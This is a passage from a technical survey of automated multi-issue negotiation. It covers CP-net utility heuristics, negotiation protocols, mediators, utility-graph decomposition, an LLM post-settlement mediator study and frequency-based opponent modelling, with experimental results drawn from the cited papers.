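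An investor who answers such questions also reveals trading plans that others could exploit. Hwang therefore tested proposals expressed partly as exposure to broad market factors instead of as exact lists of shares. These proposals achieved 88.9% of the maximum, compared with 97.3% for exact lists in the same test. In Hwang's model, the factor-based proposals were better when the cost of leaked information was high enough.

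The simulations used share data from the United States, Korea, Japan and Germany, but the investors were artificial. Their valuations followed the same type of quadratic formula as the platform's model, which made them easier to learn than real preferences might be. When Hwang distorted the model's inputs, the efficiency of the factor-based version fell from 88.8% to 82.4%.

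## Making and judging offers with a CP-net

An agent can use its user's CP-net to negotiate. When agents take turns making offers, each needs a rule for when to accept. A common rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the one the agent would make next. To apply this rule, the agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, but a CP-net leaves some pairs incomparable.

Suppose the buyer's agent in the supply-contract example has already offered its three best contracts without success. It is about to ask for fast delivery, upfront payment and a warranty when the supplier offers slow delivery, upfront payment and no warranty. These two contracts are the only pair that the buyer's net doesn't rank, so the agent can't tell whether to accept. Such pairs are much more common in larger negotiations. If a net has ten two-option issues and no arrows, 89% of pairs of outcomes are incomparable.

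### Turning the preference graph into numbers

Most negotiating programs are designed to use a utility between 0 and 1 for every outcome. In *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities*, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2014) use six heuristics to estimate these utilities from the preference graph. The graph has a node for each outcome and an arrow for each improving swap, and every path leads away from the worst outcome and towards the best. Aydoğan (2011) had already presented the same heuristics in *Negotiating with Qualitative Preferences*.

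The simplest is the depth heuristic. The depth of an outcome is the number of swaps on the longest path to it from the worst outcome, and

estimated utility = depth of the outcome / depth of the best outcome.

In the supply-contract example, the best contract has a depth of 6. The table gives the estimates from this heuristic and two others:

| Contract | Depth | Depth heuristic | Depth level heuristic | Preferred outcomes heuristic |
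|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, later, warranty | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| fast, later, no warranty | 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| fast, upfront, no warranty | 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| fast, upfront, warranty | 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| slow, upfront, no warranty | 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| slow, upfront, warranty | 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| slow, later, warranty | 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| slow, later, no warranty | 0 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

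If one outcome dominates another in the net, the depth heuristic always gives it a greater depth, because the longest path to the worse outcome can continue to the better one. But the heuristic gives the two incomparable contracts the same utility, so the buyer's agent accepts the supplier's offer. If fast delivery is worth 4 to the buyer, the preferred payment option 2 and the preferred warranty option 1, the agent accepts a contract worth 3 when it was about to ask for one worth 4. If fast delivery is worth 10, the agent still treats the contracts as equal and accepts 3 instead of asking for 10.

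The depth level heuristic uses the share of outcomes that are no deeper than a given outcome. It produces the same order as the depth heuristic but different numbers, which matters if the agent uses a cut-off. An agent that rejects everything below 0.6 would refuse the two tied contracts under the depth heuristic and accept them under the depth level heuristic. The preferred outcomes heuristic lowers an outcome's utility according to how many outcomes dominate it and how deep they are.

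The taxonomic heuristic works up the graph, setting each outcome's utility to the highest utility among the outcomes it dominates plus a random amount, so the order of incomparable outcomes depends on chance. The PageRank heuristic, adapted from a method for ranking web pages, passes each outcome's score along the arrows that leave it. In the supply-contract example, it ranks the contract with slow delivery higher, because two improving swaps lead to that contract and only one leads to the other. However, it can contradict the user's preferences. In an example from Aydoğan and colleagues, a traveller prefers three weeks to one week in summer, but PageRank gives a week by the sea in summer a utility of 0.75 and three weeks 0.74. The sixth heuristic averages four of the others.

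### How much the estimates cost

Aydoğan and colleagues asked ten students and academics to describe their holiday preferences both as a CP-net and as a UCP-net, which adds numerical utilities. The holidays had six issues and 216 possible outcomes. Participants found the numbers harder to provide, but the researchers used the UCP-nets as the true utilities.

Each person's agent negotiated ten times with each of ten opponents, which had randomly generated preferences. The agent started with the outcome it ranked highest and worked down its list. The opponents made random offers worth at least 0.6 to themselves. The table shows the results of the 1,000 negotiations for each type of agent:

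| Basis for the agent's decisions | Average utility | Lowest utility | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 0.97 | 0.84 | 43 |
| CP-net with depth heuristic | 0.96 | 0.74 | 24 |
| CP-net with taxonomic heuristic | 0.95 | 0.68 | 40 |
| Random utilities | 0.82 | 0.62 | not reported |

The average loss was small, but it depended on how much the person's net showed about their preferences. With the depth heuristic, the three people with the shallowest preference graphs (depths of 10, 13 and 14 swaps) lost 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, and nobody else lost more than 0.01. The shallowest graph has 216 outcomes on 11 levels, so the heuristic treats as equal many outcomes that the person may value quite differently.

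Ties probably also explain why the depth heuristic reached agreement so quickly, since an agent accepts any offer that ties with its own. The taxonomic heuristic has almost no ties and took nearly as many rounds as the agent with true utilities.

A second experiment used negotiations about a party with 768 possible outcomes and three sets of true utilities that all fitted one CP-net. The depth heuristic lost at most 0.02 on average. However, the opponents in both experiments were undemanding. They made random offers, didn't try to learn about the agent, and accepted its offer if a negotiation reached 500 rounds. Against opponents that bargain harder, mistakes about incomparable outcomes might lead to larger losses.

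The heuristics also need the whole preference graph. The program builds it only once, before the negotiation, but with 20 issues of two options each, the graph has more than a million nodes.

### Completing a partly stated CP-net

Users may not want to describe a complete net. In 2022, Cai, Zhan and Jiang, in *Completion of User Preference based on CP-nets in Automated Negotiation*, presented a program that starts from whatever comparisons between outcomes the user has provided. It builds a net in four steps:

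1. Find the issues without parents. An issue qualifies if one ranking of its options fits every comparison between outcomes that differ only on that issue.
2. For each remaining issue, try one parent, then two, and so on, until some preference table fits the comparisons. If several sets of parents fit, choose the one that the most comparisons support.
3. Fill any gaps in a ranking with a Borda count, a voting method that awards points for position.
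4. If no set of parents fits, choose the single parentless issue that explains the most comparisons.

In the second step, the program interprets comparisons between outcomes that differ on several issues. Suppose the buyer prefers fast delivery with later payment to slow delivery with upfront payment, and delivery is the proposed parent of payment. Then the buyer must prefer later payment when delivery is fast, when it is slow, or both. Each comparison becomes a condition with at most two alternatives, and the program can quickly check whether all these conditions can hold together.

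The agent then applies the taxonomic heuristic to the completed net. Cai and colleagues tested this in five random scenarios of five issues each, with three concession patterns. Each agent knew 20% of the comparisons that its user's true net implied. Across all scenarios and patterns, agents that completed the net averaged a utility of 0.71 against opponents that guessed their users' preferences at random, while the opponents averaged 0.47. When both agents completed their nets, their combined utility averaged 1.19, compared with 0.93 when both guessed.

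The test doesn't show how much worse the agents did because of the missing comparisons, since no agent knew its user's complete net. The 20% share is also not necessarily small. Five two-option issues produce 496 pairs of outcomes, so 20% could mean almost 100 comparisons. If the net is a tree with complete tables, the learner that Alanazi and colleagues designed needs at most 18 well-chosen questions for five such issues.

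### Agreeing on one issue at a time

Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, avoid estimated utilities altogether. Their two agents build a negotiation tree, in which each level settles one more issue:

1. A random device puts the issues in order. The tree starts with one node for each option on the first issue.
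2. In each round, both agents secretly propose one node at the bottom of the tree. Neither may propose the same node twice.
3. When both agents have proposed a node, even in different rounds, it branches into the options on the next issue.
4. The first phase ends when both have proposed the same complete deal.

An agent with a CP-net finds the best deal still reachable from each node by fixing the options already settled and running the forward sweep. It then proposes the node whose best deal it most prefers.

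Suppose the buyer negotiates with a supplier that always prefers upfront payment and no warranty. The supplier would rather deliver fast if the buyer pays upfront, and slowly if the buyer pays later. If the order is delivery, payment, warranty, the negotiation takes four rounds:

| Round | Buyer's agent proposes | Supplier's agent proposes | Node both have now proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | fast | fast |
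| 2 | fast, later | fast, upfront | none |
| 3 | fast, upfront | slow | fast, upfront |
| 4 | fast, upfront, no warranty | fast, upfront, no warranty | the complete deal |

In the first round, both agents propose fast delivery, but the buyer's agent aims to combine it with later payment and the supplier's agent with upfront payment. The final contract is the buyer's third choice and the supplier's first. It is Pareto-efficient because the two contracts the buyer likes better are worse for the supplier. Li and colleagues leave fairness to later research.

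In a second phase, the agents look for improvements. Each agent discloses the best deals from its unused nodes if its user is indifferent between them and the agreed deal, or can't compare them with it. The other agent may then replace the agreed deal with one of these. In the example, neither agent has such a deal to disclose.

Li and colleagues prove that the final deal is Pareto-optimal, but under an unusual definition. A deal fails their test if some alternative is better for one agent and the other agent's preferences don't rank it lower, even if those preferences leave the two deals incomparable. Suppose the agents had first agreed on fast delivery, upfront payment and a warranty. The buyer's agent might then have to disclose the contract with slow delivery, upfront payment and no warranty, and a supplier that preferred it could insist on the change. A buyer who values fast delivery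 at 10 would go from a contract worth 10 to one worth 3.

The protocol's main advantage is that it examines very few outcomes. The table shows averages per agent for random CP-nets, with 1,000 negotiations for each two-option case and 500 for the last row:

| Issues | Options per issue | Outcomes considered | Dominance tests | Rounds | Seconds per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 45 | 18 | 0.3 |
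| 20 | 2 | 31 | 86 | 34 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 155 | 411 | 168 | 30 |
| 25 | up to 5 | 38 | 267 | 53 | 301 |

With 100 issues, each agent considered only 155 of about 10^30 outcomes. The experiments allowed at most five parents per issue and at most one directed path between any two issues. Testing dominance is NP-complete even for graphs with this path restriction, so nets designed to be difficult could take much longer.

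The agents also reveal little. Neither sees the other's CP-net, and an agent learns that its counterpart has proposed a node only when both have proposed it. But the second phase discloses some deals outright, and the first phase can too if its last round produces both a complete deal and a match on an unfinished node.

### Mediators that read CP-nets

A mediator can search for a good deal directly if both sides trust it with their preferences. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2007) describes a program that does this for two people. Each person draws a weighted CP-net, which includes a number for the importance of each issue, and the program keeps the net confidential.

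AutoMed ranks all possible deals for each person by comparing them level by level, starting with the issues that have no parents. At each level, it adds up the weights of the issues on which a deal has the preferred option, and ranks the deal with the higher total first. Each level of the buyer's chain contains only one issue, so delivery takes priority regardless of the weights. The program therefore ranks (fast, upfront, warranty) above (slow, upfront, no warranty), even if the buyer prefers the second deal.

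Next, the program removes all deals that are not Pareto-efficient and adds up each remaining deal's positions in the two lists. Suppose the supplier from the earlier example considers payment twice as important as the warranty. Counting from 1 for the worst of the eight contracts to 8 for the best, the efficient contracts score as follows:

| Contract | Buyer | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
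| fast, later, warranty | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| fast, later, no warranty | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| fast, upfront, no warranty | 6 | 8 | **14** |

AutoMed would favour the contract that the negotiation tree produced. The method treats each step in a list as equally important, regardless of how much value the step represents.

While the two people exchange offers, the program looks for efficient deals that each person prefers to the other's latest offer. It waits until both have made an offer and doesn't interrupt if they have just agreed on some of the issues. It suggests a deal if the deal would improve on both people's own offers or help one of them considerably. If they reach an inefficient agreement, it proposes a better one.

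Chalamish and Kraus tested AutoMed on 82 students, who negotiated in pairs as Britain and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. The talks covered five issues, with 432 possible deals, and could last up to 14 two-minute periods.

| Result | With AutoMed | Without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 21 | 20 |
| Full agreements | 21 | 15 |
| Average period in which talks ended | 5.9 | 8.55 |
| Average satisfaction, Britain (out of 10) | 7.9 | 6.65 |
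| Average satisfaction, Zimbabwe (out of 10) | 6.71 | 6.63 |

The differences in agreements and speed were statistically significant. Seven pairs accepted one of AutoMed's proposals as their final deal, and 24 of the 42 participants with a mediator said it had helped. However, the control group had no mediator, so the trial doesn't show whether people benefited from the quality of the suggestions or merely from receiving some.

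The trial also provides little evidence about CP-nets. The researchers told the students what to prefer and gave AutoMed the same preferences in advance. Chalamish and Kraus (2010), in *AutoMed*, report the same results but describe the preferences as rankings of issues and options, without conditions. This later version scores a deal by multiplying each issue's importance by the relative position of the chosen option, then adding up the results.

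In a separate experiment with 24 pairs of students, one member of each pair ranked the issues and options of a job contract while the other assigned them numerical utilities. Ranking took an average of 3 minutes 32 seconds, and assigning utilities took 5 minutes 6 seconds. The students who ranked also found their task easier. For weighted CP-nets, the 2007 paper says only that people completed them within several minutes and were very satisfied with them.

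In Kyaw, Ghosh and Verbrugge's *Multi-player Multi-issue Negotiation with Mediator using CP-nets*, the parties give their CP-nets to the mediator but keep their numerical utilities private and use them to accept or reject its proposals. In their example, a mother, father and son are choosing a home. The mediator counts how many swaps separate each person's favourite from the others' favourites. It first suggests an expensive house near a park, which is the son's favourite and one swap from each parent's. The mother rejects it because its utility is 0.7 below her maximum and she will give up only 0.4. The family accepts the third proposal, a cheap house near the park. This method requires a utility for every option in each person's preference tables, whereas AutoMed requires at most one importance weight per issue.

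### What each method asks, reveals and loses

The methods make different demands on the user and expose different information:

| Method | What the user states | What leaves the user's agent | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth heuristic | a complete CP-net | offers | 0.01 of utility on average in the holiday test |
| Completed CP-net | some comparisons, 20% of those implied by the net in the test | offers | not measured against a complete net |
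| Negotiation tree | a complete CP-net | hidden proposals and a few disclosed deals | any preference between deals that the net can't compare |
| AutoMed, 2007 version | a CP-net and importance weights | offers to the other side, everything to the mediator | differences in how much value each step in a ranking represents |

For a small negotiation with a private CP-net, the depth heuristic has the best evidence, because researchers compared it with true utilities that people supplied. Of these methods, only the negotiation tree was tested on dozens of issues, but the tests did not measure how satisfied users would be with the deals. AutoMed is the only one tested on people negotiating with each other. No experiment compares all of these methods on the same preferences, and most of the results date from 2007 to 2014.

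### What counts as a solution

The depth heuristic and the negotiation tree both treat incomparable deals as interchangeable at some point. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, argue that this is a mistake. They describe a man who can't choose between private piano lessons with one teacher and a small class with another. If he were indifferent, he could toss a coin, but he wants to attend trial lessons first. They suggest that an agent facing incomparable deals should return a shortlist rather than a single deal. In the supply-contract example, the buyer's agent would show the buyer both contracts before answering the supplier.

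Estimated utilities cause another problem if a mediator uses them to decide what is fair. Nash's bargaining solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Suppose two people divide 100, and the first person's utility is the square root of their share while the second's equals their share. Nash's solution gives the first person 33.3. If the first person's utility also equals their share, they get 50, although neither person's ranking of the divisions has changed. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) gives these figures and points out that none of the well-known bargaining solutions depends on rankings alone. The depth and depth level heuristics produce the same ranking but different numbers, so choosing between them could change which deal looks fair.

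Some researchers therefore work only with rankings. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) studies two parties that take turns making offers. It finds equilibrium strategies for parties that know each other's rankings, and analyses the case where they don't. Delecroix, Morge and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-party negotiation with preferences rather than utilities*, allow incomplete preferences and more than two parties, but only one issue. They prove that cooperative agents always reach an agreement.

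A group could also combine its members' CP-nets into a single set of preferences before looking for a deal. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (Ali, Yang and Zilles, 2023) studies this for swaps, where the best combination may be exponentially large. Adopting the most suitable member's net is at most twice as bad as the best combination. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time, never does worse than adopting that net and often does much better. The paper leaves open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio substantially better than two for all groups.

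## Mediators that search for a joint deal

A mediator can find the best deal for two parties without knowing what each of them thinks of every outcome. Take the supply contract, where fast delivery is worth 4 to the buyer, the preferred payment option 2 and the preferred warranty option 1. Suppose that upfront payment is worth 4 to the supplier, no warranty 2, and the supplier's preferred delivery speed 1. A complete statement would take 16 values, eight from each side, but six are enough to identify the contract with the highest total:

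| Contract | Buyer | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, upfront, no warranty | 5 | 7 | **12** |
| fast, later, no warranty | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| fast, later, warranty | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The supplier likes the contract in the top row best, and the buyer prefers only the other two contracts in the table to it. The remaining five contracts are worse than the top one for both sides, so none of them can reach 12, and the mediator doesn't need their exact values.

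AutoMed had both sides' complete preferences before the talks began. A mediator without that information has to work out which few outcomes are worth asking the parties about.

### Bids on regions of outcomes

One solution is to let the agents pick out the promising outcomes themselves. Ito, Hattori and Klein (2007) designed such a method in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* for negotiations with linked issues, such as designing a car, where the value of a carburettor depends on the engine.

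Fujita, Ito and Klein, in *Representative-based Protocol for Multiple Interdependent Issue Negotiation Problems*, describe the method in detail. An agent's utility is a sum of constraints, each of which adds a fixed value if the outcome lies in a certain region. The negotiation has four steps:

1. Each agent picks outcomes at random and searches near each one for a better outcome.
2. If the result is worth more than a threshold, the agent submits a bid. The bid covers the whole region where the same constraints hold and states the utility of that region.
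3. The mediator examines combinations with one bid from each agent and keeps those whose regions overlap.
4. The mediator chooses the combination with the highest total. Any outcome in the overlap can be the deal.

Suppose a buyer and a supplier negotiate over ten delivery weeks and ten order sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000 units. The buyer gains 30 if delivery falls in weeks 2 to 5 and the order is for 4,000 to 7,000 units, and another 20 if the order is for 6,000 to 9,000 units. The supplier gains 40 from a medium-sized order in the middle weeks, or 55 from a small, late one. With a threshold of 35, the agents submit three bids:

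| Agent | Weeks | Units | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 2–5 | 6,000–7,000 | 50 |
| Supplier | 4–6 | 5,000–8,000 | 40 |
| Supplier | 8–9 | 1,000–3,000 | 55 |

The buyer's bid overlaps only with the supplier's bid of 40. The mediator therefore chooses week 4 or 5 and 6,000 or 7,000 units, for the highest possible total of 90.

The mediator's task closely resembles winner determination with XOR bids, since it accepts one bid from each agent and looks for the highest total. However, the winning regions must overlap because all the agents have to sign the same contract, whereas the winning bundles in an auction must not overlap. An auction can also go ahead when some bidders win nothing, but a negotiation fails if even one agent has no matching bid. If the threshold in the example were 50, the supplier would bid only on small, late orders, and the talks would fail even though a deal worth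 90 exists.

### Why region bids strain

With *b* bids from each of *n* agents, the mediator may have to check *b*^*n* combinations. Ten agents with 20 bids each produce about 10 trillion. Ito and colleagues therefore capped the number of combinations at 6.4 million, which leaves each agent with very few bids in a large group:

| Agents | Most bids per agent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,530 |
| 3 | 186 |
| 5 | 23 |
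| 10 | 5 |

The cap dates from 2005, but a computer a thousand times as fast would only double it for ten agents.

Additional issues make the shortage worse because an agent needs more bids to cover its good regions. Fujita and colleagues found that about 40% of negotiations with five agents and seven issues ended without a deal. A negotiation that reaches a deal may still miss the best one. Hailu and Ito point out in *The 4th International Workshop on Agent-based Complex Automated Negotiations* (2011) that one agent may never find the region that contains the best deal, or may value that region too little to bid on it. They think only a complete comparison of all the agents' utilities can guarantee the best deal when those utilities follow no known pattern.

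Agents also reveal information when they bid. Fujita and colleagues measure this by the "revealed area", the number of outcomes an agent's bids cover. In the example, the buyer reveals 8 of the 100 outcomes and the supplier 18. One remedy is to start with a high threshold and lower it in rounds until a deal is found, so that agents reveal no more than necessary. Fujita and colleagues combine this with a system in which the agents willing to reveal the most act as representatives. The representatives search for deals among themselves, and the other agents only accept or reject the results. The number of combinations then depends on the number of representatives, and each additional agent who isn't a representative adds only a yes-or-no question per proposal.

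Representatives don't solve the problem of having many issues. In another paper from ACAN2011, the same three researchers divide the issues into groups. Each agent works out which issues interact in its own utility function, then removes a few of these links to split the issues into clusters. The mediator merges clusters that share an issue. If one agent puts issues 1 and 2 together and another puts 1, 2 and 6 together, all three go into one group. The mediator then searches each group separately by proposing changes to one issue at a time and counting the agents' votes.

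For the same amount of computation, grouping the issues produced higher totals than a search without groups, especially when the issues had few links. However, the search ignores links between groups, so two partial deals that each look good may fit together badly.

### Utility graphs

Robu and Klein also divide the issues into clusters, but they take the links between clusters into account. They write the utility of a deal over yes/no issues as

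*U* = Σ αᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + Σ αᵢⱼₗ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ₗ + …,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the answer on issue *i* is yes and 0 if it is no. The sums run over single issues, pairs, triples and so on, and the coefficients α can be positive or negative. A utility function is *k*-additive if no term contains more than *k* issues. A plain weighted sum is 1-additive. The first bidder's valuation in the auction example, 10*ab* + 6*c* − 4*abc*, is 3-additive.

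A utility graph has one node for each issue and an edge for each pair of issues that share a term. A term with three or more issues becomes a single hyperedge that connects them all. Robu, Somefun and La Poutré had earlier used such graphs in *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs* to help one agent bargain with another over many issues.

For the supply contract, let *d* = 1 mean fast delivery, *p* = 1 later payment and *w* = 1 a warranty. Adding a constant for the contract where all three are 0, the utilities are:

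- Buyer: 3 + 2*d* − 3*p* − *w* + 4*dp* + 2*pw*
- Supplier: 6 + *d* − 3*p* − 2*w* − 2*dp*
- Total: 9 + 3*d* − 6*p* − 3*w* + 2*dp* + 2*pw*

The graph for the total has two edges, delivery–payment and payment–warranty. No term contains both delivery and the warranty, so once payment is fixed, the mediator can choose the other two separately. With upfront payment, the total is 9 + 3*d* − 3*w*, which has a maximum of 12 with fast delivery and no warranty. With later payment, it is 3 + 5*d* − *w*, which is at most 8. The best deal therefore has upfront payment, fast delivery and no warranty, and the parties can divide the gain with a side payment.

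### Fixing the issues that link the clusters

The same steps work for larger graphs. The mediator overlays the two parties' graphs and looks for a cut-set, a small group of issues whose removal splits the graph into clusters. Robu and Klein find it with an existing program, hMETIS. The mediator then tries every combination of options on the cut-set issues. For each combination, it finds the best setting of each cluster separately and adds up the results. The combination with the highest sum gives the best deal.

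With |*C*| cut-set issues and clusters of sizes |*P*₁|, …, |*P*ₘ|, the number of evaluations is

2^|*C*| × (2^|*P*₁| + … + 2^|*P*ₘ|).

Without the decomposition, the count would be 2 to the power of the total number of issues, because the clusters' counts would be multiplied instead of added.

Robu and Klein's small example has eight issues, one of which links a cluster of four to a cluster of three. Checking every deal takes 2^8 = 256 evaluations. If the mediator fixes the linking issue at "yes" or "no", it can search the two clusters separately, which takes 2^4 + 2^3 = 24 evaluations. Doing this for both values takes 48 evaluations, a reduction by a factor of 5.3, although the paper gives it as four.

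In the supply contract, the same count is 2 × (2 + 2) = 8, which equals the number of possible contracts, so the decomposition saves nothing. It saves much more on larger graphs. If one issue links two clusters of ten issues each, the number of evaluations falls from 2,097,152 to 4,096. If fixing six issues in a 100-issue negotiation leaves five clusters of at most 20 issues each, the number falls from 1.27 × 10^30 to about 336 million.

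The mediator has to choose how finely to divide the graph. Large clusters take a lot of computation to search, but dividing the graph into smaller ones requires more cut-set issues, each of which doubles the work. In tests on artificial graphs with 1,000 issues, about 40 clusters of roughly 25 issues required the least computation.

### Results by type of graph

Robu and Klein compared three ways of generating graphs with as many links as issues. In a scale-free graph, a few issues have many links and most have only one or two. In a small-world graph, most links connect neighbours and a few reach further. In a random graph, any two issues are equally likely to be linked.

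| Type of graph | Average evaluations, 50 issues | Cut-set, 50 issues | Cut-set, one graph with 100 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 60,669 | 2–4 | 3 |
| Small-world | 142,336 | 4–5 | 7 |
| Random | 806,912 | 8–10 | 12 |

The mediator needed 13 times as many evaluations for random graphs as for scale-free graphs with the same number of issues and links. Additional links make any graph harder to split, and if nearly every issue is linked to every other, the mediator has to check almost every deal. Robu and Klein expect real preferences to resemble scale-free graphs, because such graphs are common in e-commerce and on the web, but they didn't test this on the preferences of actual negotiators.

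The largest negotiations Robu and Klein ran to the end had 200 issues, but they also suggest that negotiations over thousands or even tens of thousands of issues could be feasible. Their figures don't support the upper end of that range. In scale-free graphs with up to 10,000 issues, the cut-set contained about 2.5% of the issues. For 10,000 issues that is 250, so the method as described would have to try 2^250, or about 10^75, combinations. Splitting the graph repeatedly might help, since a cluster is unlikely to be connected to every cut-set issue. They mention this but report no test of it.

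Hadfi and Ito (2014), in *Addressing Complexity in Multi-Issue Negotiation via Utility Hypergraphs*, search such graphs without a cut-set. Their program passes information about utility along the hyperedges, and it did better than earlier sampling-based methods on random hypergraphs.

### Evaluations and questions

Robu and Klein count every evaluation as a query to the parties. A software agent might answer 60,669 queries, but a person couldn't. The method assumes that the mediator already knows which issues are linked. In *Retrieving the Structure of Utility Graphs Used in Multi-Item Negotiation*, Robu and La Poutré propose learning these links from past deals. Once the mediator knows the links, it needs only 101 value queries to work out one party's full utility function over 50 issues with 50 links. It asks for the value of the deal with "no" on every issue, the 50 deals with a single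 "yes", and the 50 deals with "yes" on only one linked pair. Subtracting these answers from one another gives every coefficient of the utility function, and the mediator can then do all the evaluations itself.

If the parties can give exact values, the decomposition therefore reduces computation but not the number of questions. Learning both sides' preferences completely then takes fewer questions, even though the mediator needs only one good deal.

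People find it hard to give exact values, so Robu and Klein also tested comparison queries. For each cluster, the mediator sorts the possible settings by each party's preferences. It goes down one party's list and discards any setting that is worse for both parties than one higher up. It can stop at the other party's favourite, because every setting below it is worse for both. If the mediator treats the supply contract as a single cluster and goes down the buyer's list, it stops at the third contract, the supplier's favourite. These first three contracts are the Pareto-efficient ones.

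On scale-free graphs with 20 to 100 issues, asking for comparisons took 4 to 5.5 times as many queries as asking for values. It would still save effort if a comparison took less than about 18% of the effort of a valuation. Hudson and Sandholm assumed 10% in their auction experiments, but nobody has measured the ratio for negotiations like these.

The mediator also can't tell from comparisons which of the three efficient contracts has the highest total, so it needs another rule for choosing one or has to let the parties bargain over the shortlist.

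### Improving a deal that already stands

All these mediators depend on what the parties are willing to disclose. A buyer who urgently needs a product has good reason to hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more money. Even if the mediator promises confidentiality, the buyer may not want to reveal the deadline, since it could still influence the price the mediator proposes.

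In 1985, Howard Raiffa suggested the post-settlement settlement, in which a neutral mediator steps in after the parties have reached a deal on their own. The mediator questions each party separately and proposes a new deal, which replaces the original only if both accept.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains why this makes disclosure safer. Once the price is settled, the seller can't use the buyer's deadline to raise it, because the buyer can reject any change. The buyer can therefore mention the deadline, and the seller, who had avoided seeming eager, can also admit to wanting a quick sale. The paper cites a similar pattern in a procurement experiment where suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Only 42% recommended it before the auction, when doing so could increase competition, but 94% of winning suppliers recommended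 it afterwards.

The protection isn't complete, because the parties still have to divide whatever the new deal adds. Someone who reveals a strong wish for a change may have to give up more to get it.

Earlier programs that suggested improvements after a settlement had little success. According to Yang and Nyarko, 163 pairs in one study had reached inefficient deals, but only 52 entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their deal. The programs calculated their suggestions from numerical preferences stated before the talks, and some people's preferences had changed since. The parties also had to reopen negotiations with each other to improve their deal.

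Yang and Nyarko replaced both steps with a language model. In January 2026, 344 participants negotiated online in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake, and the owner of a small business wanted it. Each participant earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the deal was for them. Both members of a pair could earn the full bonus.

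In the control group, the first deal was final. In the treated group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence for three minutes. It had access to the deal and the chat but not the participants' private instructions, so its only information about their interests was what they chose to share. A second stage of the program used both interviews to draft a new deal, and each side privately accepted or rejected it.

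Of the 75 treated pairs in this part of the analysis, 65 accepted the proposal, or 87%. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. The survey covered 319 participants who had reached a deal, including those in treated pairs that turned the proposal down:

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final deal | 5.64 | 4.90 |
| Deal feels fair to both sides | 5.55 | 4.84 |
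| Satisfied with the process | 5.84 | 5.20 |
| Deal is clear and easy to carry out | 6.21 | 6.17 |

The difference in satisfaction was 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant.

The program left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. The improvements came from terms that the participants had mostly left out. Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained anything besides a price, while every proposal did. Nearly all the proposals set a closing date or payment terms, and most specified who would handle the transfer of the domain. The model found these terms without building a utility graph or eliciting any numbers.

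High acceptance shows that most participants thought the new deal was at least as good as the old one. Because the researchers did not assign points to the possible terms, they could not measure how much value the program added or missed. A pair could accept a small improvement while overlooking a much larger one.

The higher satisfaction is also hard to attribute to the new terms. Nobody interviewed the control group, so treated participants may have been happier partly because someone had asked what they wanted. The instructions also told them that the AI system would look for "win-win improvements", which may have influenced their ratings. AutoMed's trial had a similar weakness. Yang and Nyarko suggest giving the control group a comparable interaction after the negotiation and using issues with known payoffs. They also propose checking later whether people carry out the added terms and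 still value them, which was impossible here because the domain was fictional.

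## Inferring the other side's preferences from its offers and words

A party that refuses to answer questions still has to make offers, and every offer is evidence of what it wants. An agent can use this evidence to build an opponent model, an estimate of the other side's preferences.

An agent usually sees only a few offers from which to infer the other side's preferences. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) puts the usual length of a negotiation at 5 to 30 moves. *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies* (Tykhonov, 2010) gives a figure of seven or eight offers when people negotiate, far too few to train a neural network. Offers also don't state how much the side making them values each term. If the supplier proposes upfront payment and slow delivery, the buyer's agent can't tell which of the two the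 supplier wants and which is a concession.

Even a rough model of the counterpart's preferences can be useful. According to the survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2016), an agent looking for Pareto-efficient deals over several issues needs at least an estimate of how the counterpart ranks the outcomes. To estimate this ranking from a handful of offers, the agent has to make assumptions about how the counterpart bargains.

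### Counting what changes

One common assumption is that negotiators give way first on the issues they care about least. If so, the most important issues change least from one offer to the next, and a frequency model simply counts. In a simple version with *n* issues, every issue starts with the same weight and gains a small amount ε each time it stays the same in two successive offers:

*w*ᵢ = (1/*n* + ε*s*ᵢ) / (1 + ε Σ*s*ⱼ),

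where *s*ᵢ is the number of times issue *i* has stayed the same. The score of an option is the number of offers that contain it, divided by the number that contain the most frequent option on that issue. The estimated utility of a deal is the weighted sum of its options' scores.

Take the supplier from the earlier example, to whom upfront payment is worth 4, no warranty 2 and the preferred delivery speed 1. If the supplier starts with its best contract and works down its list, its first four offers are:

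| Offer | Payment | Warranty | Delivery | Worth to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upfront | no | fast | 7 |
| 2 | upfront | no | slow | 6 |
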